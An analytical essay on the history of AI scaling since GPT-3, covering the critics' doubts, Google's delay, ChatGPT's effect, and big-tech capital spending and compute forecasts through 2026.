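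GPT-3, announced in May 2020, was the first serious test. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Ziegler and colleagues (2020) described each task to the model in words, usually with a few worked examples, and did no further training. GPT-3 came close to specially trained models on some tasks but did poorly on others. Brown and colleagues warned that some results were hard to interpret because the model had trained on so much of the web. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reports that average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and rose faster when the model received examples. GPT-2 had mostly lacked this ability to pick up a task from examples.

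In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen writes that loss fell by about half from GPT-2 to GPT-3, from 3.3 to 1.73. He seems to have mixed units, since 3.3 is GPT-2's loss in bits, while the formula he used for GPT-3 gives nats, and a nat is 1.44 bits. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the real fall was about a quarter. This strengthens the enthusiasts' case, because the same new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss.

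### Would the curves bend?

Some people expected models to stop improving with size, and before GPT-3 they had evidence for it. Even Branwen thought the gains from scale had begun to shrink, based on the results of several large models from 2019 and 2020, including Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG. He had expected that by about 100 billion parameters it would be hard to justify building larger models. GPT-3 exceeded that size, and its performance stayed on the earlier trend.

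A bend in the curve is also hard to interpret. When Hestness and colleagues trained language models on larger portions of text, the models began to do worse than the power law predicted. The researchers took this as a sign that their settings were wrong, and changing them usually closed much of the gap. A laboratory that gave up at that point would have reported in good faith that scaling had stopped working.

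Kaplan and colleagues expected a limit because their own formulas eventually conflict. Under their recipe, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times larger on only twice as much text. With text growing so slowly, the loss can fall only as compute to the power −0.03 under their formula for data. Under their formula for compute, the loss falls faster, as compute to the power −0.050, so the predicted loss eventually drops below what that amount of text can support. They put this limit at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, though they said it could be ten times higher or lower, and expected a loss of 1.7 there. They speculated that a model at that point might have learned everything reliable that text can teach.

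GPT-3's loss was about 1.73, so on the most pessimistic reading it had almost reached the limit, and the companies that declined to build a larger model weren't ignoring the research. But the largest training runs have now used more than ten times the compute at the upper end of the range and progress has not stopped, so the belief that scaling would end soon after GPT-3 was wrong.

A narrower version of this doubt, that simply adding parameters was a poor use of money, would have been right about how models were trained in 2020. In 2022, DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed its earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. The solution was to train smaller models on much more text, which also counts as scaling.

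### Prediction without understanding

Many critics accepted that the loss would keep falling but denied that this would lead to understanding. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 2018 that deep learning needs too much data and copes badly with situations unlike its training data, and that researchers should combine it with explicit rules and symbols. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, because it never connects them to anything outside the text. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate one of them. The octopus could keep up small talk, but it would not know what to say if the other islander were facing a bear and asked how to make a weapon out of sticks.

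Enthusiasts answered that good enough prediction requires understanding. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example of a model choosing between "he" and "she" for a woman called Janelle. Always choosing correctly, instead of guessing, would lower the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the difference at once. The last small improvements in loss could therefore require most of what people call intelligence. Branwen admitted that he had never found this argument convincing before GPT-3. Reaching such a low loss might have needed more text than exists, or a design that nobody had invented.

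The most careful criticism came from a blogger who accepted most of the enthusiasts' case. In a draft written in July 2021, nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, divided it into four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding compute and data.
2. This could continue until a model has found every pattern in human writing.
3. A model that had done so would have a large share of all human abilities.
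4. Models gain ability quickly enough along the way for this to matter.

The blogger agreed with the first three steps and rejected the fourth. People should prepare for a noticeably smarter model if it takes ten times the compute, but if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times, the first three steps have no practical importance.

The evidence for the fourth step was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and nost thought the tests couldn't show this. A mouse in a maze shows what it can do because it wants the food. GPT-3 only continues a text, so it may fail a test because it has misidentified the task. A larger model may also score better only because it identifies the task more reliably. With a few examples, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either the tests greatly underestimated GPT-3, or a 500-fold increase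 in size had added very little.

The blogger nost had the same complaint in mind when calling GPT-3 a "disappointing paper", a phrase people later quoted as an example of failing to see GPT-3's importance. It meant that the experiments were a poor way to measure a possibly remarkable model. When the draft came out in November 2021, nost no longer endorsed every claim in it and added that a better testing method had existed since March.

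The draft also predicted that larger models would be very useful for routine work with language but wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. They would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and little would come of it. The prediction about usefulness has held up well, but the predicted limits on their intelligence have not, because in July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

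This took more than scaling up text prediction. Developers had also used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, and the models reasoned at length before replying. Marcus was right that something would have to be added, although so far it has mostly been more training rather than the symbols he recommended. Bender and Koller's argument is harder to judge because it is about meaning, and a correct answer doesn't prove that a system knows what the words refer to. But it has been a poor guide to what language models would be unable to do, since current models routinely handle questions like the one about the bear.

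Scaling has also not fixed some of the weaknesses that critics pointed out. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen predicted in 2022 that the largest vision models would no longer be fooled by images subtly altered to trick them. He added in 2025 that this remains unproven and that researchers have dropped the question. He also expected models to learn continually from experience. He says research still supports this, but developers don't yet use it in practice. Language models still state falsehoods confidently, which Marcus had complained about.

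### Too expensive to be worth it

Other researchers thought scaling might work but was a bad use of money and energy. *The Scaling Hypothesis* reports that many considered it absurd to spend a hundred times more than GPT-3 had cost, and thought the field would make more progress with methods small laboratories could afford. Branwen is sarcastic about these researchers and quotes none of them at length, so his account probably makes them sound less reasonable than they were.

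Academics' objection to the cost was partly about who would be able to do the research. A university laboratory couldn't have paid for a $5m training run even if it had been certain of the result. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a discussion of GPT-3, records that one participant compared such models to particle accelerators, because both need large teams with many kinds of expertise. The objection about energy was weaker for running the model than for training it. Generating 100 pages with GPT-3 took about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few cents.

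Branwen's own figures could have supported the sceptics. He estimated that GPT-3's prediction error was about twice a human's, and that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times as much compute, which would have cost around $10tn in 2020. He called the extrapolation irresponsible. If AI systems had needed to predict text as well as people do to be useful, the cost objection would have held for many years. But the largest runs have used only a few hundred times GPT-3's compute, and software developers already use the resulting models widely. Companies have since decided that far larger runs are worth paying for, though whether they will earn the money back is a separate question.

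### Running out of text

The last kind of doubt concerned data. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that a system can reach almost any level of skill at a task given enough training data. He concluded that skill is a poor measure of intelligence and proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. Hestness and colleagues' results fit this criticism, because they found no design change that made a network learn faster from additional data.

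In 2020 a shortage of text seemed far away. GPT-3 had trained on 570 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Under Kaplan and colleagues' recipe, a thousandfold increase in compute would need only about 6.5 times more text. DeepMind's findings in 2022 made the problem worse, because they implied that text should grow roughly with the square root of compute, so a thousandfold increase would need 32 times more. By this rule, the growth in compute since GPT-3 already requires at least 17 times as much text. Developers have found enough to keep scaling so far.

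Chollet's point about efficiency has held up better than any forecast of an early shortage. Language models still need far more training text than anyone could read in a lifetime, even though more data and compute have made them much more capable.

### Why Google did not build GPT-3 first

Google had invented the transformer, but Branwen thought its two laboratories lacked conviction about scaling. In his account, neither avoided large models altogether. DeepMind would spend heavily on scaling a design once that design had solved a hard problem, as with AlphaZero, but a giant text predictor didn't fit its piece-by-piece plan, which might take another decade or two. Google Brain trained some very large networks of a cheaper type, mainly because it hoped to use them in products like Google Translate.

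Branwen also points to incentives. DeepMind had Google's money and a large share of the field's best researchers, so it could be patient. OpenAI had neither, and would probably have lost if it had copied DeepMind's approach. If scaling failed, OpenAI would be no worse off than if it had never tried. Two laboratories that gave scaling the same chance of success could therefore have made different decisions.

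Branwen was an outsider who inferred what the laboratories believed from their publications and from the contempt for scaling that he saw among researchers on Twitter. His main evidence was that by 26 October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3 appeared, nobody else had published a comparable model larger than Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters. But laboratories don't announce a project when they start it. DeepMind didn't describe Gopher publicly until December 2021, though it had apparently begun the work long before. Google had also scaled up language models before GPT-3 with T5, which was about seven times as large as GPT-2.

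Most of the industry insiders Branwen quotes worked at OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, one of its founders, recalled that when the company started training an AI to play the video game Dota 2, people said existing methods had no chance, and some of his colleagues thought reinforcement learning might be a dead end. The existing methods then worked extremely well at a larger scale. Greg Brockman, another founder, said the team kept expecting to hit a limit but never did. These recollections support Branwen's claim that OpenAI was unusually confident in scaling and suggest that this confidence came from experience, but they don't explain why Google held back.

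The neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick and his colleagues at DeepMind had been surprised to find that networks learned how to learn, whatever their design. So at least some people there had seen a version of what made GPT-3 remarkable. This makes it less likely that DeepMind lacked the evidence, and more likely that it interpreted the evidence differently or had other priorities.

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reports that by May 2022 both DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling, and lists Gopher, Chinchilla and Google's PaLM among the results. Branwen thought that DeepMind had moved fairly fast and Google Brain perhaps a little more slowly. In 2020 he had written that rivals were too set in their philosophy to admit a mistake until it was too late, and that GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. He was wrong about both. Since the laboratories changed their plans within two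 years, their disbelief was probably weaker than he had thought. By 2022 he considered fear of bad publicity a bigger obstacle at the large companies and expected it to stop them from releasing their best models to the public, but the release of ChatGPT soon showed that he was wrong about this too.

### What researchers believed in 2022

Branwen's impressions can be compared with a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the survey, which ran in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT. The survey asked respondents whether they agreed with each of a series of statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree.

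Michael and colleagues asked respondents whether scaled-up versions of established techniques, with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". A large majority disagreed, and respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues would agree. When asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, respondents expected "hardware and data scaling" to be the most popular answer, but more of them chose problem formulation and task design.

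Most NLP researchers doubted that scaling would be enough and overestimated their colleagues' enthusiasm for it. This fits Branwen's observation, from the same month, that opponents of scaling were still the large majority but had come to see themselves as a powerless minority. It is almost the reverse of executives privately believing in scaling but keeping quiet because they think nobody else does.

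But the statement was so strong that a researcher who expected scaling to solve nine important problems out of ten should have disagreed with it, and could still have recommended spending $1bn on a larger model. Other answers were more favourable to large models. A narrow majority thought that recent large-scale modelling was progress towards artificial general intelligence, and respondents split almost evenly on whether language models could understand language.

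The sample was also small and skewed towards academics. Michael and colleagues analysed 327 responses, about 5% of the researchers they wanted to reach. 73% of respondents worked in academia and 22% in industry, which included the companies that could afford large models. Americans were overrepresented and researchers in China underrepresented. The survey is good evidence that scepticism was common among people who published on language, but much weaker evidence about the few who controlled large budgets.

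Forecasters with no career invested in a rival method also underestimated progress. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores a year later on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Both scores exceeded the forecasts, MATH by a wide margin. These forecasters could already see what GPT-3 had done, so attachment to older methods can't be the whole reason people underestimated scaling.

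### How much of the doubt was a mistake

Before January 2020, doubts about scaling were mostly reasonable given the limited evidence. Language modelling had the least promising curve of the four fields that Hestness and colleagues tested, nobody had published a reliable formula for the effect of model size, and several large models had seemed to give diminishing returns.

Kaplan and colleagues' formulas weakened the case for doubting scaling, but it was still reasonable to think GPT-3 would disappoint. It was over 100 times larger than any model they had trained, and they had warned that the trend might fail not far beyond that size. Not trying was much harder to justify for a company that could spend $5m to find out. Most sceptical researchers never had that choice, so their opinions delayed GPT-3's successors only if they influenced somebody who could pay for them.

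Anyone who still said after May 2020 that the scaling curves had already started to flatten was contradicting the best available measurement. The claim that lower loss didn't mean greater intelligence remained defensible for at least another year, because the tests were poor. Those who argued it best, such as nost, said what evidence they wanted. Many others dismissed GPT-3 without naming anything that a larger model would fail to do, so no result could have proved them wrong. Supporters were often just as vague about what larger models would learn.

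Where researchers were wrong to doubt scaling, they can't have been wrong for very long. *The Scaling Hypothesis* claims that the world's computing resources and scientific budgets could have produced GPT-3 decades earlier. This is hard to believe, because one of the largest supercomputers of 1998, performing three trillion operations a second, would have needed more than 3,000 years to train it. The transformer and the V100 chips on which Jones based his cost estimate both date from 2017. A company convinced of scaling would have needed some time to buy the chips and learn to use them together, so it could have started on something like GPT-3 in about 2018. OpenAI was at most two years late, and it spent part of that time on GPT-2 and on measuring the scaling curves. Google turned to scaling sometime between 2020 and 2022, a recognition lag of two to four years.

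## Spending between GPT-3 and the surge after ChatGPT

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, but total capital spending by the largest technology companies didn't surge until 2024. Capital spending is money for things that last for years, such as buildings, power equipment and computers. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, deserves much of the credit it usually gets for the surge, but some of the most important commitments to larger models came before its release, and one came before GPT-3.

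### What investors made of GPT-3

In June 2020, OpenAI began to let selected developers use GPT-3 through an API. Two venture capital firms published their impressions at the end of July. USV's *Some Thoughts on GPT-3* called the model "a major step forward" and suggested some uses, including two that are now common for language models. GPT-3 could draft replies for customer-support staff to check, which would let them handle far more requests, and it could take over some of the tedious work of coding user interfaces.

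Two days later, Chen and Chokshi (2020) were nearly as enthusiastic in *16 Minutes on the News #37*, a podcast from the firm Andreessen Horowitz. Frank Chen was most struck that GPT-3 had apparently learned to add two-digit numbers just by reading text, although it failed with four digits. He imagined a start-up that raises $10m and spends half of it on data, machine-learning staff and computing. He hoped a later version of GPT-3 could cut that $5m to $100,000. But he thought it was "too early to tell" whether anybody could build a business on the current version. A payment service does one clearly defined job, but nobody knew which jobs GPT-3 could do reliably.

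That was a sensible answer for an investor deciding whether to back a start-up. These investors had seen the commercial potential within two months and were waiting for evidence that the model was reliable enough. Some start-ups went ahead anyway. Jasper, which used GPT-3 to write marketing copy, was valued at $1.5bn in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

### Microsoft invests in stages

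Microsoft put its first $1bn into OpenAI in July 2019, ten months before GPT-3. A month earlier, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had emailed the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to say he had become "very, very worried" when he looked at how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. The email came out in 2024 during an American antitrust case against Google. Scott wrote it before anyone knew how the investment would turn out, so it is better evidence of Microsoft's motives than a later interview would be. It suggests that fear of a rival mattered at least as much to Microsoft as belief in OpenAI's method.

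Microsoft then built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips, which it announced in the same month as GPT-3. Over the following years, Microsoft invested another $2bn in OpenAI without announcing it. In June 2021, its subsidiary GitHub previewed Copilot, a program that suggests computer code using OpenAI's Codex, and began charging for it a year later.

Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, had challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass an advanced school biology exam, and expected this to take two or three years. In September 2022, OpenAI showed him GPT-4 passing one. By October, newspapers had reported talks about a much larger investment, and in January 2023 Microsoft committed a reported $10bn.

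Microsoft's investments therefore grew from $1bn to $2bn to $10bn, and the company could see results before each increase. This is much closer to the behaviour Christiano expects than to a board going from nothing to the full amount after one exciting result. ChatGPT may have hastened the last investment, but Microsoft had already seen a better model in private.

### Google keeps its chatbot to itself

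Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT. Its researchers described one called Meena in January 2020, and in May 2021 the company announced LaMDA, a much larger successor with 137 billion parameters. Google later put LaMDA's training compute at 3.55 × 10²³ operations, 13% more than GPT-3's.

According to the *Wall Street Journal*, two of LaMDA's creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed Google to let the public use it. Executives refused because they thought LaMDA didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. In August 2022, Google let some people try LaMDA, but only in an app that restricted them to a few narrow activities, such as a conversation about dogs.

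After ChatGPT's release, Google's staff asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. The American broadcaster CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told them false answers would damage Google's reputation more than a small company's. Meta had just had this problem with Galactica, a language model for scientists. It released Galactica on 15 November 2022 and took the public version down within three days because users kept getting confident nonsense from it. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later with many of the same faults, but people loved it. An executive who had just watched Galactica fail could reasonably have expected ChatGPT to fail too.

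Google knew large chatbots were possible because it had already built one, but it greatly underestimated how tolerant the public would be of errors.

### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT was a modest technical advance. OpenAI built it from a model that had finished training early in 2022, then trained it further using people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI had already used this method to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions better. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen describes ChatGPT as a somewhat improved InstructGPT with a more convenient web interface. He thinks its popularity surprised everyone partly because ordinary people don't know in advance what will convince them. A chatbot might not have become this popular until GPT-4, or until a later one had a more appealing personality.

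Access changed the most with ChatGPT. Until November 2021, developers had to join a waiting list to use GPT-3, and even after that they needed some skill at phrasing a task as text for the model to continue. ChatGPT was free and answered questions asked in ordinary language. Branwen had written in May 2022 that the gap between the best AI and the average AI was the largest in a long time. People were judging the whole field by poor free translations and YouTube captions, which came from old or cheap models. ChatGPT suddenly gave them a model much closer to the best.

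ChatGPT also made demand visible. A million people signed up within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. According to press reports, OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was less than $30m, and it had told investors to expect $200m in 2023. By the end of 2023 its revenue was running at about $1.6bn a year, which gave any board that had doubted it evidence that customers would pay for a language model.

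Rivals reacted within weeks. Google's managers declared a "code red" in December, and in February 2023 the company announced Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100bn of market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public in March. In April it merged Google Brain and DeepMind. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the merger ended work on Gato, DeepMind's single model for games, robotics and conversation, because the new laboratory had to concentrate on a rival to ChatGPT. Branwen had predicted that fear of bad publicity would prevent such releases, and he calls this his most important wrong prediction.

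Google learned little about language models between November and February that it didn't already know from LaMDA. But staying out became riskier, because people might start asking ChatGPT the questions they used to type into Google. This looks like the waiting game in which companies all move at once because they think less will be left for latecomers, although ChatGPT's popularity also gave them better evidence of demand.

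### What investors did

Share prices are separate evidence of when investors changed their minds. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang estimated how much of the work at each listed American company a system like ChatGPT could help with. They used a language model to assess thousands of tasks from a database of occupations, then combined the results with data on each company's workforce. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in companies with high estimates returned about 0.4% a day more than shares in companies with low estimates, or about 4% more over ten trading days.

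GPT-3 had been able to draft text for two and a half years by then. If investors had already worked out what that was worth, a friendlier version of the same technology should hardly have moved prices. But two weeks is a short period, and it included a US inflation report and an interest-rate decision. The most exposed companies also tend to be in industries like software, whose shares could have moved for other reasons. The study measures how investors valued companies that might use AI, not whether anyone would pay for a larger model.

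Private funding changed more sharply. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 puts private investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) at $25.2bn in 2023. That was about 30 times the 2019 figure and nearly nine times the 2022 figure, which was therefore about $2.8bn. But total private investment in AI fell from about $125bn in 2021 to $91.9bn in 2022, according to the Index's 2023 edition, and fell again in 2023. Investors were therefore moving money from other kinds of AI to generative AI, and a few large deals with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic made up much of the increase.

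Professional analysts were still underestimating Nvidia's sales nearly six months after ChatGPT's release. On 24 May 2023, Nvidia forecast sales of $11bn for the following quarter, while analysts had expected about $7.2bn. Its shares rose 24% the next day, and the quarter's sales came to $13.5bn.

### The surge in capital spending

The figures up to 2025 in this table come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data centres. The 2026 range is the total of the forecasts that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had given by the end of October.

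| Year | Capital spending | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97bn | – |
| 2021 | $131bn | +35% |
| 2022 | $159bn | +21% |
| 2023 | $154bn | −3% |
| 2024 | $241bn | +56% |
| 2025 | $416bn | +73% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $720bn–$740bn | +73% to +78% |

The fall in 2023 is surprising, since it was the first full year after ChatGPT. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly review by the investor Charles Fitzgerald, shows that Microsoft, which knew OpenAI's work best, raised its spending by 45% that year, while Meta and Amazon's cloud division cut theirs. Google's spending had been flat or lower for a few years and did not speed up noticeably until more than a year after ChatGPT. It then rose by 63% in 2024 and 74% in 2025.

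Nvidia's sales to data centres rose from $15bn in its financial year ending in January 2023 to $47.5bn in the next one. Technology companies were therefore buying far more AI chips in 2023 while spending less on other things. Their total spending only began to rise once they also needed new buildings for the chips.

Even companies convinced of AI's value hesitated. In late 2024, Microsoft slowed its construction of data centres, gave up leases for several gigawatts of capacity and told investors that its spending would grow more slowly. A quarter later, it reversed its decision to slow spending growth.

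Forecasts of the four companies' 2026 spending rose during the year. In February, Angelo (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the companies planned to spend more than $630bn. After the first-quarter results, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) put the range at $695bn to $725bn. By October, the range was $720bn to $740bn, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. The companies had spent over $210bn in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1tn is likely.

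The four companies can no longer easily pay for this from their income. In 2025, capital spending took about 72% of the cash their businesses generated. The cash left over fell to $62bn in the year to September 2026, from $209bn a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218bn of bonds in the first nine months of the year. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays *Financial Times* reporting, the companies lost almost $900bn of market value after publishing their third-quarter results.

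### Jones's hundredfold forecast

Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects a hundred times larger within months. The table shows how training compute actually grew. The figures for Gopher and PaLM assume six operations per parameter per token. The last two figures are estimates by the research group Epoch AI, because neither company has published its own.

| Model | Announced | Months after GPT-3 | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
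|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 0 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 19 | 5 × 10²³ | 1.6 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 23 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 34 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 43 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 160 |

The hundredfold increase took between 34 and 43 months. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute grew about 4.4-fold a year, slightly slower than before. Lohn and Musser (2022) note in *AI and Compute* that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the best-known model of 2012, or more than fivefold growth a year. If that rate had continued, GPT-4 would have used over a hundred times GPT-3's compute. Compute for the largest training runs therefore neither jumped nor accelerated after GPT-3.

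DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, about six months after GPT-3, so announcement dates make the response look slower than it was. A large competitor reacted within months, as Jones expected, but its model used 1.6 times GPT-3's compute instead of 100 times.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. Its developers and funders had therefore committed to a 67-fold increase when the public had barely heard of language models. ChatGPT can't have caused that increase, although it helped cause the much larger spending on data centres that followed.

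Jones was right that companies would pay for such models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100m, around 20 times Jones's estimate of the cost of GPT-3's compute. At GPT-3's price per operation, GPT-4 would have cost about $335m, so computing had become considerably cheaper, as Jones expected. He was wrong about the timing and about companies skipping the intermediate steps. Each new model gave the people funding the next one a chance to see what they would be paying for.

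### Christiano's spending condition

Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the field went from $100bn of research spending in its entire history to $1tn, ten times as much, in a single year. Total capital spending has not grown nearly that fast. The four companies had spent about $1.6tn on capital projects by the end of 2025, according to Platformonomics, and their forecast spending for 2026 is less than half of that.

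That comparison favours the ramp view too much, because most of the older money went on warehouses and ordinary computing. A stricter test counts only spending above the 2022 level and treats all of it as AI spending. That gives $82bn in 2024, $257bn in 2025 and about $570bn in 2026. If total spending reaches $1tn in 2027, the excess that year will be about $840bn. On this count, spending would take three years, instead of one, to rise from roughly $80bn in the field's entire history to around $1tn a year.

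Three years is still very fast, but it leaves time to learn from results. Epoch AI fitted a steady growth rate to the quarterly spending of the same four companies and Oracle, and found growth of 72% a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025, with a likely range of 66% to 78%. Between 2020 and 2022, spending had grown by about 28% a year on Vanguard's figures. The growth rate therefore more than doubled, but spending passed through every level in between, so the increase was a ramp rather than a jump.

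Generative AI start-ups came closer to meeting the condition. They raised $25.2bn in 2023, nearly nine times as much as in 2022, but that was a fortieth of the sum Christiano had in mind.

A weakness of these tests is that Christiano was talking about research, whereas the companies' capital spending also pays for running existing models for customers, and they don't reveal the split. A laboratory could move a large share of its computers from customers to research very quickly, and the capital spending figures wouldn't show it.

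In the same conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed what things getting "crazy" would look like. Christiano's examples included Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and chip-making expanding enough to drive up the price of everything it needs. Google expects to spend $195bn to $205bn on capital projects of all kinds in 2026, and has committed to another $924bn of future purchases. In April, Platformonomics noted that the companies' main complaint had changed from a lack of capacity to the soaring cost of components, so each dollar was buying less. Christiano's example of chip-making driving up prices has therefore at least partly happened. His Google example would require the company to spend most of that money on automating AI research, which it hasn't said it will do.

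### His forecast about Nvidia

Christiano's prediction about Nvidia was easier to check. He thought the company was selling its chips at ten times what they cost to make and "can't maintain that markup". He expected Google to catch up, computing to get cheaper and Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC. He had lost a similar bet the year before, when his other chip shares rose by 50% and Nvidia's by 70%.

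He lost again. Nvidia's gross margin rose from about 62% in its financial year ending in January 2021 to about 75% four years later. By mid-2025 its shares had risen roughly sevenfold since the conversation, while TSMC's had about doubled.

Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that a tenfold markup was hard to reconcile with Christiano's view that large profits attract competitors. Christiano replied that Nvidia's lead hadn't been worth much, because the company had never sold many chips for uses other than games. That was a fair answer then, but the lead became worth hundreds of billions of dollars after 2023, and Nvidia still kept it.

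*What crash?* (2025) attributes this to software. By their specifications, chips from Nvidia's rival AMD offered more computing per dollar, but AMD's software was so poor that buyers couldn't make full use of them. The essay identifies Google's own chips as the serious threat to Nvidia, if Google ever sold them to other companies. Google has since begun selling them, and according to Fitzgerald, the cost of building up stock for these sales was one reason for Google's negative cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Christiano may therefore have been right about the direction of change but too early by five years or more.

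This counts against the idea that competition quickly removes any large advantage. But it gives little support to the idea that valuable opportunities stay secret, because everybody could see Nvidia's profits. Rivals failed to capture them because catching up was hard.

### Why the money came late

Branwen blames the slow response to GPT-3 partly on a shortage of chips during the pandemic. In 2022, many researchers had never got hold of an A100, which Nvidia had released two years earlier, and were still using its predecessor. But the shortage mostly affected universities and hobbyists. According to a Wired article, Nvidia's sales to data centres were $6.7bn in a year, or about $1.7bn a quarter. A model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would have needed $500m of chips at Jones's price, or about 30% of a quarter's sales. Jones had thought it would take a full quarter's sales. Some of the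 $6.7bn was for networking equipment, so the share of chip sales was somewhat higher. Even so, a large customer should have waited months for its chips rather than years, and Google also designed its own.

He also thinks the pandemic distracted almost everyone who might have paid attention to AI. This is hard to test, though the distraction probably did affect how many people read about GPT-3. The explanation is weaker for the large technology companies, which were not too distracted to raise their capital spending by 35% in 2021.

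Interest rates are an even worse explanation. American rates were close to zero from GPT-3's announcement until March 2022, so borrowing for a speculative project was as cheap as it has ever been. The surge began after rates had risen above 5%. Higher rates do help explain why private investment in AI fell in 2022, and why Meta and Amazon were cutting costs in 2023. Branwen wrote in May 2022 that venture capital was shutting down for a while. He wasn't very worried, because he thought hardware would keep improving and people could make up for the delay later.

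Disbelief mattered, and it took several forms. Some people doubted that larger models would be more capable, as most of the language researchers surveyed in 2022 did to some degree. Others doubted that anyone could keep paying for them. Lohn and Musser wrote around the end of 2021 that the growth in training compute clearly couldn't be sustained for long. But the leading laboratories were less sceptical than their public silence suggested. DeepMind had trained Gopher by the end of 2020 and Google had trained PaLM by early 2022, which they wouldn't have done if their managers had thought scaling was worthless. Doubt didn't stop them from training larger models, but it could explain why Gopher used 1.6 times GPT-3's compute instead of 100 times.

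The lack of a product explains more of the delay in capital spending than any of these. A company needs a $10bn data centre if hundreds of millions of people want to use its model every week, but not to train one model for $100m, and before ChatGPT there was little sign of that much demand. OpenAI's income of less than $30m in 2022 could justify another training run, but not a worldwide building programme. If this explanation is right, most of the spending since 2023 is a response to demand that nobody could measure earlier, and only a small part of the delay was a recognition lag.

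However, nobody could measure the demand because nobody had released a good chatbot that was free and easy to use. Google could have done so with LaMDA in 2021. The trial would have cost little, since the model already existed, but Google's managers feared for the company's reputation and had a profitable search business to protect. Their concern about search has proved reasonable. In October 2026, according to Finance.ua, Google's management admitted that its AI answers and its Gemini chatbot still didn't bring in as much advertising income as ordinary search links. A company with no search business had much less to lose by releasing a chatbot.

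## How fast unused capacity can be taken up once it is noticed

Jones expected training compute to grow a hundredfold within months of GPT-3, but that took about three years. The length of this kind of catch-up depends on the slack at the start (S), the factor by which affordable scale grows each year (g), and the factor by which the largest system grows each year (r).

Each year the capacity builders use grows by a factor of r and the ceiling rises by a factor of g, so the slack shrinks by a factor of r/g. A starting slack of S is gone after ln S / ln(r/g) years. The table gives this time for a starting slack of 100 and a ceiling that doubles every year.

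| Yearly growth of the largest system | Time to close the slack | Size of the final system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | never | – |
| 3 times | 11.4 years | 260,000 times the first |
| 5 times | 5.0 years | 3,300 times the first |
| 20 times | 2.0 years | 400 times the first |
| a single run uses everything | none | 100 times the first |

Only the bottom row shows a jump in scale. The other catch-ups are gradual, and the slower ones end with much larger systems because the limit on system size keeps rising in the meantime.

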